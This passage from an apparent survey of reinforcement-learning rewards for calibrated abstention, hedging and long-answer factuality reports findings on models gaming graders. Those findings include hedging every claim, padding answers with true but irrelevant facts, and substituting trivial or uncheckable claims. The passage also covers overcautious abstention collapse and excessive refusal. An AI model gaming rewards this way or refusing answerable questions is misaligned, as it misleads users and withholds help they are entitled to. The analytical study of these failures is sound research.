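| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 halved the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by less than four percentage points. The model also largely abstained when it should have. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while models trained only for accuracy were wrong on nearly all of them.

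Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for an abstention, but they judge it by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much worse a mistake is than no answer.

### Guessing and needless refusal

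The model guesses when the penalty for wrong answers is too small. Mohamadi and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, it almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Penalties of 1 to 5 cut the errors to a few percent, and the model abstained mainly on the harder puzzles. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

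The drawback of a high penalty was clearer in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 trained for a set of competition mathematics problems. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then abstained 34.4% of the time, and right answers fell from about 89% to 63%. If the model's underlying ability stayed the same, about three-quarters of the abstentions replaced answers that would have been right. These abstentions follow the rule, because a 75% chance of being right is below the 91% threshold. But if a wrong answer does less than ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, many of them are needless.

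Some abstentions also depend on chance. When the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again, up to 64 times in all. This raised the share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers from about 3% to about 7%.

A strict grader can push a model to abstain, as a high penalty does. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. They attribute this to the check's cruder signals. It would make sense if the check missed correct answers. If it recognized only half of them, a model that is right 90% of the time would appear to be right 45% of the time, below the 50% threshold.

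Supervised training can also make a model refuse too often. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to write "I don't know" for questions it failed in earlier samples. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, a model trained this way on factual questions abstained on 91.3% of grade-school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Their own model scored 84.6% on the same problems.

### How a model can learn to refuse everything

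A model facing a penalty of 20 for wrong answers should still answer the questions on which it is more than 95% sure. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* why training can make it abstain on those questions too.

Suppose the model answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a number that training adjusts. If answering every question loses points on average, the early updates lower v. Because questions share parameters, this also makes the model less likely to answer questions it knows. Training changes v at a rate proportional to σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which approaches zero as the model stops answering, so the reward eventually has almost no effect on v. The KL penalty should pull the model back toward its original behavior, but that pull is multiplied by the same factor, so it weakens too.

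Che and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model whose first token determined whether it answered. They tracked 500 trivia questions that the model got right 94% to 97% of the time when made to answer. In all three runs, its median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. The median stayed at 1.000 when the team removed the reward signal from the harder questions in the training mix, so the model had learned to refuse the easy questions from its rewards on the harder ones.

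A larger, 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps, though this was a single run. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a milder collapse with a penalty of 10, in which abstentions on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300. Without a penalty, their model solved about 84% of the puzzles, so answering everything would lose points under a penalty of either 10 or 20, which is a necessary condition for collapse in Che and colleagues' theory.

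The reward curve can hide excessive abstention. When answering every question gives a negative average reward, the average rises toward zero as the model abstains more, which looks like progress. Developers also have to track how many questions the model answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, further distorts training. Suppose seven of eight replies are abstentions and one is a wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, and a right answer in its place would have an advantage of +2.65. When attempts are this rare, training behaves as though the penalty were 1, so it encourages answers with a 60% chance of being right even if the developer has set a threshold of 90%.

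To fix this, Che and colleagues require an answer during training, reward accurate confidence as well as correctness, and apply the threshold only after training. With this method, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so the experiment doesn't show that confidence the model states in writing would work as well.

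### One model for many thresholds

A fixed penalty suits one level of risk, but a doctor and a quiz player may want different thresholds. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried stating the threshold, t, in the prompt. For each training problem, they drew t at random between 0 and 1 and applied the matching penalty. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 learned to abstain, but at much the same rate whatever t was. It abstained too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

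Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success with a single model trained on five penalties. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. They suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training. *TIAR* (2026) avoids the problem by adjusting its reward to each question's difficulty, so the user doesn't set a risk level.

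*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces Wu and colleagues' failure to the same division by the standard deviation. In most groups, the replies earned only one or two distinct rewards, so the advantages did not depend on the size of the penalty, and the model got little information about what the threshold meant.

After they removed the division, the very large penalties at high thresholds made training unstable. They therefore multiplied all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)^b, which leaves the best decision unchanged, and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. The model learned from strong differences between thresholds early in training and from smaller, steadier rewards later.

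With this method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and 49% at a threshold of 90%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When He and colleagues restored the division, the model's behavior again did not depend on the threshold. This is good evidence for their explanation of Wu and colleagues' result. It is less clear that the division explains Mohamadi and colleagues' result, because at least their puzzle experiments used a version of GRPO without it.

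The model adjusts to the threshold but falls short of it, reaching 81% accuracy when asked for 90%. The shortfall was worst on obscure factual questions, where the model could answer only about 5% correctly but still attempted too many.

Wu and colleagues' alternative was to have the model state a confidence q, and to abstain on its behalf whenever q is below t. The model doesn't need to know the threshold, so its reward can be an average over all of them. To keep the penalties finite, they rescaled the rule to give 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which leaves the best decision at each threshold unchanged. The answer counts at thresholds up to q, and the abstention counts above it. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives

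- for a right answer, q + (q − q²) = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²;
- for a wrong answer, −q + (q − q²) = −q².

This is the RLCR reward, correctness plus the Brier score. Averaging the original rule without rescaling it gives the Brier-log hybrid, which punishes overconfidence more because the penalties at high thresholds are so large.

Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with the Brier version. On 100 very hard competition problems, calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after correctness-only training, and accuracy was slightly higher (39.5% against 36.1%). The improvement carried over only partly to SimpleQA's factual questions. Calibration error there fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46, about the same as that of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model got only 6% of these questions right and was still far too confident, although Wu and colleagues describe calibration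 as a transferable skill.

He and colleagues compared their method, which states the threshold in the prompt, with RLCR plus an external cutoff. With 4-billion-parameter models, their method fell short of the requested accuracy by less on average (0.013 against 0.090), but RLCR had the better overall score for right and wrong answers (0.235 against 0.214). With 30-billion-parameter models, their method did better on both measures. The RLCR model they trained stated confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points, so cutoffs of 72% and 78% had the same effect.

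### Why hedges escape a true-or-false grader

Suppose a model answers that the Cape Orrin lighthouse "may have opened in 1907", when the true date is 1911. Taken literally, the sentence means only that 1907 is possible, so a grader that must mark it true or false has no clear basis for choosing. It could ignore "may" and mark the date wrong, treat the sentence as an abstention, or accept it as true.

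The most damaging grader gives full credit when a hedged claim is right and does not penalize it when it is wrong. The expected reward for a hedged answer is then p, the probability that the claim is right. This is higher than the expected reward for a plain answer under any penalty and the 0 for abstaining, so the model does best by hedging whenever it has any doubt. Che and colleagues note that if a judge model sometimes credits hedged text, the reward departs from a proper scoring rule roughly in proportion to how often this happens.

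One solution is to score the hedge explicitly in the reward. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write a special marker when it was unsure of a fact during its reasoning, but the model still had to give an answer.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5 | −2 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0 |

If p is the probability that an answer is correct, a marked answer has an expected reward of 3.5p and an unmarked one 7p − 2. The marker therefore raises the expected reward only when p is below about 57%. A further penalty applies when the marker appears more than twice.

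Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with an uncertainty marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain probably came from better formatting, since the share of replies with a proper answer line rose from 59% to nearly 100%.

A single marker of doubt can't express the many degrees of doubt found in ordinary language. A developer can instead assign a probability to each phrase, for example 60% to "probably" and 30% to "possibly", and apply a proper scoring rule. This works only if readers assign roughly the same probabilities to those phrases. Otherwise the model can earn a good score for "possibly" while readers take the word to mean different odds.

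Another approach scores a text by what a reader would conclude from it. In 2024, Band and colleagues proposed linguistic calibration, which counts a text as calibrated if people who read it can make calibrated predictions. They first taught a model to include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance" in long answers. During reinforcement learning, a simulated reader used the text to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the reward depended on how well those probabilities matched the truth. Every hedge can therefore raise or lower the reward without a fixed dictionary of what hedges mean, though the score depends on how closely the simulated reader resembles real ones.

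### Confidence for each sentence

A single confidence estimate for a long answer can't show which parts are doubtful, so *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to add an estimate to each sentence. Tan and colleagues describe the reward as a log score that depends on that estimate and on whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. The estimates improved and carried over to unfamiliar topics and short answers.

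Because the method aims at accurate confidence rather than accurate sentences, the model has an incentive to replace uncertain facts with obvious ones unless a separate reward covers useful content. The log score is best when the outcome is certain, so stating "Lighthouses help ships" with 99% confidence will usually score better than giving the opening date with a calibrated 60%.

Checking every sentence also takes a lot of work, and Wu and colleagues tried to avoid it by training on the final answer alone. Their model gave a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, and the reward took either the product or the lowest of these values as the confidence in the whole answer. The product can hide overconfidence in individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each give a product of about 11%, which is reasonable for a solution that is probably wrong, but 80% is far too high for each step if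 several contain errors. When the lowest value is used, the confidence in the whole answer can be low only if the model gives at least one step a low confidence.

A GPT-5 judge then checked the steps. Training reduced calibration error from 0.46 to 0.26 with the lowest value and to 0.31 with the product. With the lowest value, a correct step had higher confidence than an incorrect one 79% of the time, up from 62%. Training on final answers can therefore teach a model something about which of its steps are wrong, though its confidences were still quite inaccurate.

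In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) instead want the confidence stated in each sentence to match the model's own uncertainty. They estimate this uncertainty by sampling several responses and measuring how consistent the responses are. If the model gives 1907 in half of its responses, it should state "1907" with about 50% confidence.

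During training, the model also predicts what share of its sentences state confidences that match these estimates. The method compares this prediction, P, with the actual share, F, by calculating Z = 1 − (P − F)². When a reply's confidences match better than average for its group, the method multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 + Z, so more accurate predictions strengthen the reinforcement. Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning.

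Consistency can't replace a check against the facts. If the model wrongly answers 1907 in every sample, stating that date with complete confidence still matches its own uncertainty perfectly. Liu and colleagues therefore add separate rewards for correct answers and for confidence that matches accuracy.

In a second stage, another model turns each confidence into a suitable hedge and revises the text. One reason for separating the stages is that reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few repeated outputs, and the usual measures of faithful uncertainty don't penalize repeating the same hedge. The separation also prevents gaming the reward through wording, because the reward is applied to the numerical confidences before the hedges are written. On average, people preferred the resulting expressions of doubt to those of the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons.

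### When hedging everything pays

Whether hedging every claim increases a model's reward depends on the grader, even though a hedged error looks less serious than a confident one. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the other half. The table compares its average reward when it expresses doubt only where warranted with its average when it adds "probably" to every answer.

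| Reward | How the grader treats "probably" | Doubt where warranted | Hedging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Ignores it | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Threshold rule, t = 0.75 | Ignores it | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| Threshold rule, t = 0.75 | Counts it as abstaining | 0.30 | 0 |
| Threshold rule, t = 0.75 | Credits right answers, excuses wrong ones | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Correctness plus Brier | Reads it as 60% | 0.45 | 0.36 |
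| Log score alone | Reads it as 60% | −0.47 | −0.67 |
| Guo and colleagues' marker | Treats it as the marker | 2.68 | 2.10 |

Hedging every answer earns more reward only with the lenient grader. It makes no difference under a correctness-only reward, so that reward doesn't train the habit out of a model that already has it. Hedging every answer earns less under the other rewards, for reasons that vary. When the threshold rule ignores "probably", the model loses reward by attempting the hard questions instead of abstaining. When "probably" counts as abstaining or as the marker, the model loses credit on the questions it knows well. Under the Brier and log scores, it loses reward on both easy and hard questions, because 60% is too low for the easy ones and too high for the hard ones.

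Expected calibration error would not reveal the problem. The model is right 60% of the time overall, so stating 60% confidence on every answer gives an error of zero, even though the reader can't tell the strong answers from the weak ones. The Brier score, however, is 0.09 higher than it would be if the model stated its actual chance of being right on each answer. This increase equals the variance of those chances.

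That disadvantage shrinks when the questions are similar in difficulty. If every answer has about a 60% chance of being right, "probably" is always accurate and the model should always use it. Likewise, the model should always use Guo and colleagues' marker if every answer has less than a 57% chance of being right. To learn when to leave a hedge out, a model needs training questions that it can answer reliably as well as ones that it can't.

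## Rewarding factual accuracy in long answers

A grader can check the year the Cape Orrin lighthouse opened against an answer key, but a page-long history of the lighthouse may contain thirty claims, some true and some false. Most methods for rewarding factuality in long answers therefore check each claim separately and base the reward on the share that the evidence supports.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

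Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual method for measuring factual accuracy in long answers in *FActScore*. They broke biographies written by chatbots into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. Whole sentences were too coarse to score because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Two tools from 2024, SAFE and VeriScore, use web search instead of Wikipedia.

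Suppose a model writes, "The Cape Orrin lighthouse opened in 1907 and stopped operating in 1998." The pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model splits the sentence into two claims, one for each date.
2. A search engine retrieves evidence about each claim.
3. A language model compares each claim with its evidence. Here it finds support for 1998 but not for 1907.
4. A formula divides the number of supported claims, F, by the total number, T, to give a factual precision of 1/2.

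Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked is difficult. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that FActScore can produce claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. SAFE adds a step that rewrites such claims and another that drops irrelevant ones, but the second step also removes claims worth checking. VeriScore reads each sentence together with its neighbors and is designed to extract only verifiable claims. People preferred its lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. But when Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, they got identical lists for fewer than half of them.

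The choice of evidence used to check facts can matter more than the choice of model. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed.

At the judging step, a true claim without evidence gets the same label as a false one. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results. The evidence supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and was inconclusive for the remaining 42%. VeriScore labels the last two groups "unsupported", although the evidence contradicted only 9 of those 144 claims. Amatya and colleagues audited 300 claims and found that, where both human annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward with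 this error would penalize many true but poorly documented facts, so a model could increase its reward by replacing an obscure detail with a well-known one.

The automatic version of FActScore estimated a model's average precision to within 2% of human results. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average over many answers, so the scores of individual answers may be less accurate, and training uses those individual scores.

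Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so VeriScore's overall score combines it with a rough measure of recall, F/K, capped at 1. K is the median number of claims a group of models makes on the same kind of question. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group could move the score of identical answers by more than 0.1.

Such checks were long hard to use in reinforcement learning because they were expensive and slow. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check one biography. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained on about 16,000 answers, which would have cost around $64,000 to check at that price. The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes per answer, or 22 days for 16,000 answers checked one at a time. The Meta team cut the time per answer to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel,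 using 32 high-end graphics processors just to run the language models.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore uses about 33 searches and 334,000 input tokens to check each answer. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) made the process 6.6 times faster by training one model to extract and judge the claims together.

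### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used claim checking to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They first had a larger model write 7,000 factual questions that resembled real users' requests. For 3,000 of these, Llama wrote ten answers with reasoning, and supervised fine-tuning on the most precise answer taught it the format. The other 4,000 questions served for reinforcement learning, with four answers per question and a version of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The reward was

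F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · 1[better than the reference].

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second rewards detail, with each additional supported claim adding less than the one before. The third rewards relevance. The untrained Llama writes its own answer and judges whether the new one is better, and the term is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance, and a badly formatted answer gets −1.

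The team tested the models on six sets of questions, including biographies and prompts chosen for their difficulty. They used VeriScore's original models to check the claims and GPT-4o to compare each answer with the untrained model's. The table gives averages over the six sets. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer.

| Training | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
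|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then length-matched preference pairs | – | – | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, light detail weight | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
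| All three, heavy detail weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

In fact-checking, the model trained for precision and detail had the highest precision and 63% more supported claims than the untrained model, but GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers in almost two-thirds of comparisons. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the trained model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

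In one early experiment, the model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered a long list of correct facts about immigration law instead. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

Adding the relevance reward to the precision reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, but lowered precision by 1.6 percentage points and the number of supported claims by one per answer. The team's main model used both rewards. Its precision improved most on the hardest set of questions, from 22.2% to 54.8%, although GPT-4o preferred its answers there only 47.1% of the time.

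With the heavy detail weight, the model made 88% more supported claims than before training, but the win rate fell below 50% again. The weights help explain this, because winning the comparison adds only 0.1 to the reward. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 at the heavy weight, so padding can make up for much of the reward lost by a less relevant answer. At the light weight, doubling adds only 0.007. Surprisingly, this small term raised the number of supported claims from 30.0 to 38.3 when there was no relevance reward, though part of that difference may be chance variation between training runs.

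### Why a precision reward can lengthen answers

A precision reward may shorten answers, because a model can raise its precision by leaving out anything doubtful. Min and colleagues warned of this in 2023, and the team at Meta reports much shorter answers in some experiments. In the run above, however, the precision reward alone increased the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, while supervised fine-tuning cut detail by more than a quarter.

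The 1 in the denominator is a likely reason.

| Answer | Plain precision, F/T | Smoothed precision, F/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One true claim | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Five true claims | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fifty claims, 80% of them true | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Fifty true claims | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Under plain precision, a single safe claim already earns the maximum. Under smoothed precision, it earns only half. Suppose the model adds one more claim, which has probability p of being supported. The expected score becomes (F + p)/(T + 2), which is higher than F/(T + 1) exactly when

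p > F/(T + 1).

The model therefore gains by adding any claim whose chance of passing is higher than the answer's current score. After supervised fine-tuning, average precision was about 56%, so a claim with a 70% chance of passing would usually help, and a textbook fact about lighthouses would help nearly every time. The gain shrinks as the answer grows, from about 0.024 for a sixth true claim added to five to only 0.0004 for a fifty-first added to fifty.

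Smoothing discourages very short answers but encourages padding with true statements, because in an answer about Leon Wildes the formula gives a fact about immigration law as much credit as a fact about him.

Matching the length of training examples has a similar weakness. The preference pairs in the table are used in direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another in a fixed set of pairs. For each question, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the two answers with the largest gap in precision, provided their lengths differed by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the more precise answer would usually be the shorter one, and the model could learn to be brief. The limit worked as intended, since the trained model made slightly more supported claims than the untrained one. But its win rate was only 37.8%, because answers of equal length can still differ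 in relevance.

Overly short answers remain a problem when training gives a model no reason to write more. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with FAITH, a method developed on short factual questions, and then asked it for biographies. Its answers averaged three words. It had the highest precision of the six models they compared, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but it gave 0.4 supported claims per answer, while the untrained model gave 12. A high precision score can therefore mean little without a count of claims. They attribute the short answers mainly to the supervised examples, not to FAITH's reward.

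### Rewarding only answers without a contradiction

Padding an answer raises its reward because each true claim earns some credit. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) removes that credit with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A 32-billion-parameter grader model compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives a reward of 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Because the grader checks the answer in one pass instead of splitting it into claims, training ran two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

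Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others. The expected reward is 0.95 for one claim, 0.60 for ten and 0.08 for fifty. An extra fact can never raise the reward, however likely it is to pass, so the Leon Wildes strategy of listing facts about immigration law doesn't help.

The table compares methods on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. For long answers, it gives the share of claims the evidence did not support, and for short questions, the share of wrong answers when the model could say "I don't know". AlpacaEval uses a judge model to rate the general quality of answers.

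| Training | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Length-matched preference pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, mostly because the model dropped wrong claims. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

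The reward formula by itself favors saying as little as possible, because every extra claim adds risk and "I don't know" earns the full reward. The KL penalty kept the model from going that far. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a penalty weight of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 preserved answer quality. They also stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, including AlpacaEval, so the stable AlpacaEval score in the table partly reflects this rule.

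A grader that checks only for contradictions also accepts invented claims that no document mentions. In Song and colleagues' human study, claims that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted were 15 times as common as claims that it contradicted. The problem may be smaller here because the team collected documents relevant to each training question in advance. Their final evaluation of long answers also required support for each claim, and the model still improved.

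The model trained with the VeriScore reward scored much lower on AlpacaEval, and Chen, Asai and colleagues found that it gave irrelevant facts and vague, trivially true statements. But their VeriScore reward seems to have had no relevance term, so it resembles the Meta team's precision-only reward, which also lowered the win rate. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the binary reward is better than a reward that combines precision and relevance.

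Rewarding the model for the share of claims that the documents did not contradict again led it to give true but less relevant statements. This suggests that looking for contradictions is not enough to stop padding, and that the important step is scoring the answer as a whole.

### Checklists of what an answer should contain

A more direct remedy for short or irrelevant answers is to reward recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. This requires a list of those facts. *VeriFact* (2025) provides such lists for a benchmark, drawn from answers written by humans and advanced models, and reports that high precision does not always come with high recall.

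Li, Wang and colleagues built the lists for training from the model's own answers. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each question, extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They kept the supported claims and removed duplicates and unimportant items, which left a checklist of true facts that the model can express.

During training, a grader marks each item on a checklist as present, contradicted or missing. Suppose the checklist for the Cape Orrin lighthouse has three items: it opened in 1911, it has a granite tower and it stopped operating in 1998. An answer that says the lighthouse opened in 1907 and stopped operating in 1998, but doesn't mention the granite, has one item present, one contradicted and one missing. Its recall is 1/3, and its precision on the checklist is 1/2. Adding a fact about another lighthouse would change neither number, because the checklist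 doesn't cover it.

The checklist can't catch false claims about anything it doesn't cover, so the team trained a small model to estimate whether a claim is true without searching for evidence. They used its average score across all claims as a truthfulness reward. Adding a safe, off-topic fact could still raise that average, but a length penalty and a separate reward for general quality discourage this.

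The next table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Precision and recall come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Recall counts supported claims up to a target of 32. The win rates come from two other sets of questions and compare each trained model with the model before training.

| Factuality reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
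|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.66 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Checklist only | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Half checklist, half truthfulness | 0.68 | 0.55 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.37 | 0.72 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

With the truthfulness reward alone, the model became so cautious that recall fell by almost half. Adding the checklist prevented this, but without the truthfulness reward, the checklist did little to improve precision. The win rates are very high partly because the baseline was weak. It was the model before this training, which had learned only to predict text and had to imitate ten example answers.

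Li, Wang and colleagues also compared their method with simpler rewards, starting from a version of the model that had already learned to reason. A FActScore reward raised precision on LongWiki from 0.53 to 0.65 but lowered recall from 0.50 to 0.47. Adding a reward for the number of claims gave a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.62. The full method, which uses the checklist, gave a precision of 0.60 and the highest recall, 0.66. Rewarding the number of claims achieved most of that improvement in recall. The test also measured recall by counting claims, so the results can't show whether the checklist led the model to include more important facts.

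The checklists take about 20 hours to prepare, after which training needs no searches. Scoring an answer took 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.6 for FActScore when both ran in parallel. The main drawback is that a checklist can include only facts that appear in the eight answers the model wrote before training, so the reward teaches the model to state more of what it already knows but not to learn new facts. Li, Wang and colleagues also warn that the method could reinforce the model's errors, although checking claims against Wikipedia should remove many of them.

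### How well the gains hold up

The Meta team did not have people check the facts in its results, explaining that this would have been too expensive. The researchers acknowledge that their model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks. They reduced this risk by using different language models for training and testing, but both sets of models followed the VeriScore procedure, so they may share its weaknesses, such as giving full credit for off-topic facts.

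Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the training independently, using about 11% of the original number of steps and training only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 21.2 in the original. On a set of general factual questions, it rose by 2.8 points, compared with 19.5. The number of supported claims fell in both cases, whereas it had risen in the original. As Amatya and colleagues note, a run this short is weak evidence about what the full method can do.

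Their analysis of the reward is more informative. They counted "filler" claims, which are true but do not address the prompt, and found that biographies with more of them tended to get a higher reward. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained filler. However, filler was about as common in the other models' long answers, so this short training run may not have caused it. Adding the relevance reward made no measurable difference.

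When Amatya and colleagues stopped giving credit for irrelevant claims, measured precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions. They used a model to identify and remove those claims, but where both human annotators agreed, the annotators confirmed only 55% of its removals. A training reward that checked every claim's relevance with that error rate would often penalize facts that belong in the answer.

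In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the VeriScore and binary rewards on several models. They used the VeriScore measure that combines precision and recall, averaged over five question sets.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Reliability labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
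| Qwen3, 14 billion | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards clearly helped Llama, the model that the Meta team had used, but did almost nothing for the two smaller Qwen3 models. By contrast, Chen, Asai and colleagues reported large gains from the binary reward on the same two Qwen3 models. They measured only the share of unsupported claims, while Luo and colleagues also counted the supported claims in each answer. A model that improves mainly by leaving out false claims will gain less on Luo and colleagues' combined measure.

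The last column shows Luo and colleagues' own method, which uses supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. They used VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then removed or toned down anything in the final answer that came from an unreliable step. The model learned from these examples to label its own reasoning and to answer mainly from the reliable parts. Because the training examples are fixed, the model has less opportunity to find answers that exploit the fact-checker. The labels still contain VeriScore's errors, and the evaluation also relied on VeriScore.

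The incentive to game the reward remains when a model is given documents to work from. *FActScore* noted in 2023 that the search-based chatbot Perplexity AI often copied search results even when they had little to do with the question. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that rewards for staying faithful to retrieved sources teach models to copy from them, and that common defenses only move the problem elsewhere. A copied sentence is almost certain to pass a check against its source, whether or not it helps answer the question.

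## Making vague and uncheckable claims cost something

Facts about immigration law add nothing to an answer about Leon Wildes. But a model can also stay on the subject and say almost nothing about it. Suppose it is writing about the architect of the Cape Orrin lighthouse, who is as fictional as the lighthouse and was born on May 3, 1874. If the model is unsure of the date, it can write something safer instead:

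- A trivial claim, such as "He was a human being," is true of every architect.
- A coarse claim, such as "He was born in the nineteenth century," is informative but leaves about 36,500 possible dates.
- An uncheckable claim, such as "He is widely seen as influential," is one that no evidence could settle, because it doesn't specify who holds this view or how many people would have to.

A fact-checker that works claim by claim will normally find support for both the trivial claim and the coarse one, and give each as much credit as the exact date. Fact-checkers differ in how they treat the uncheckable claim. Rajendhran and colleagues point out that FActScore and SAFE try to check everything a model writes. VeriScore ignores opinions, advice and fiction, so the remark about influence affects neither the number of supported claims nor the total.

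This means uncheckable claims aren't penalized. If an answer has ten checkable claims and evidence supports eight, its precision is 80%. Replacing the two unsupported claims with opinions raises it to 100%. The detail reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used wouldn't fall, because it counts only supported claims. It also counts a claim that gives only the century of an event as much as one that gives the exact date.

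### How trivial and repeated facts inflate precision

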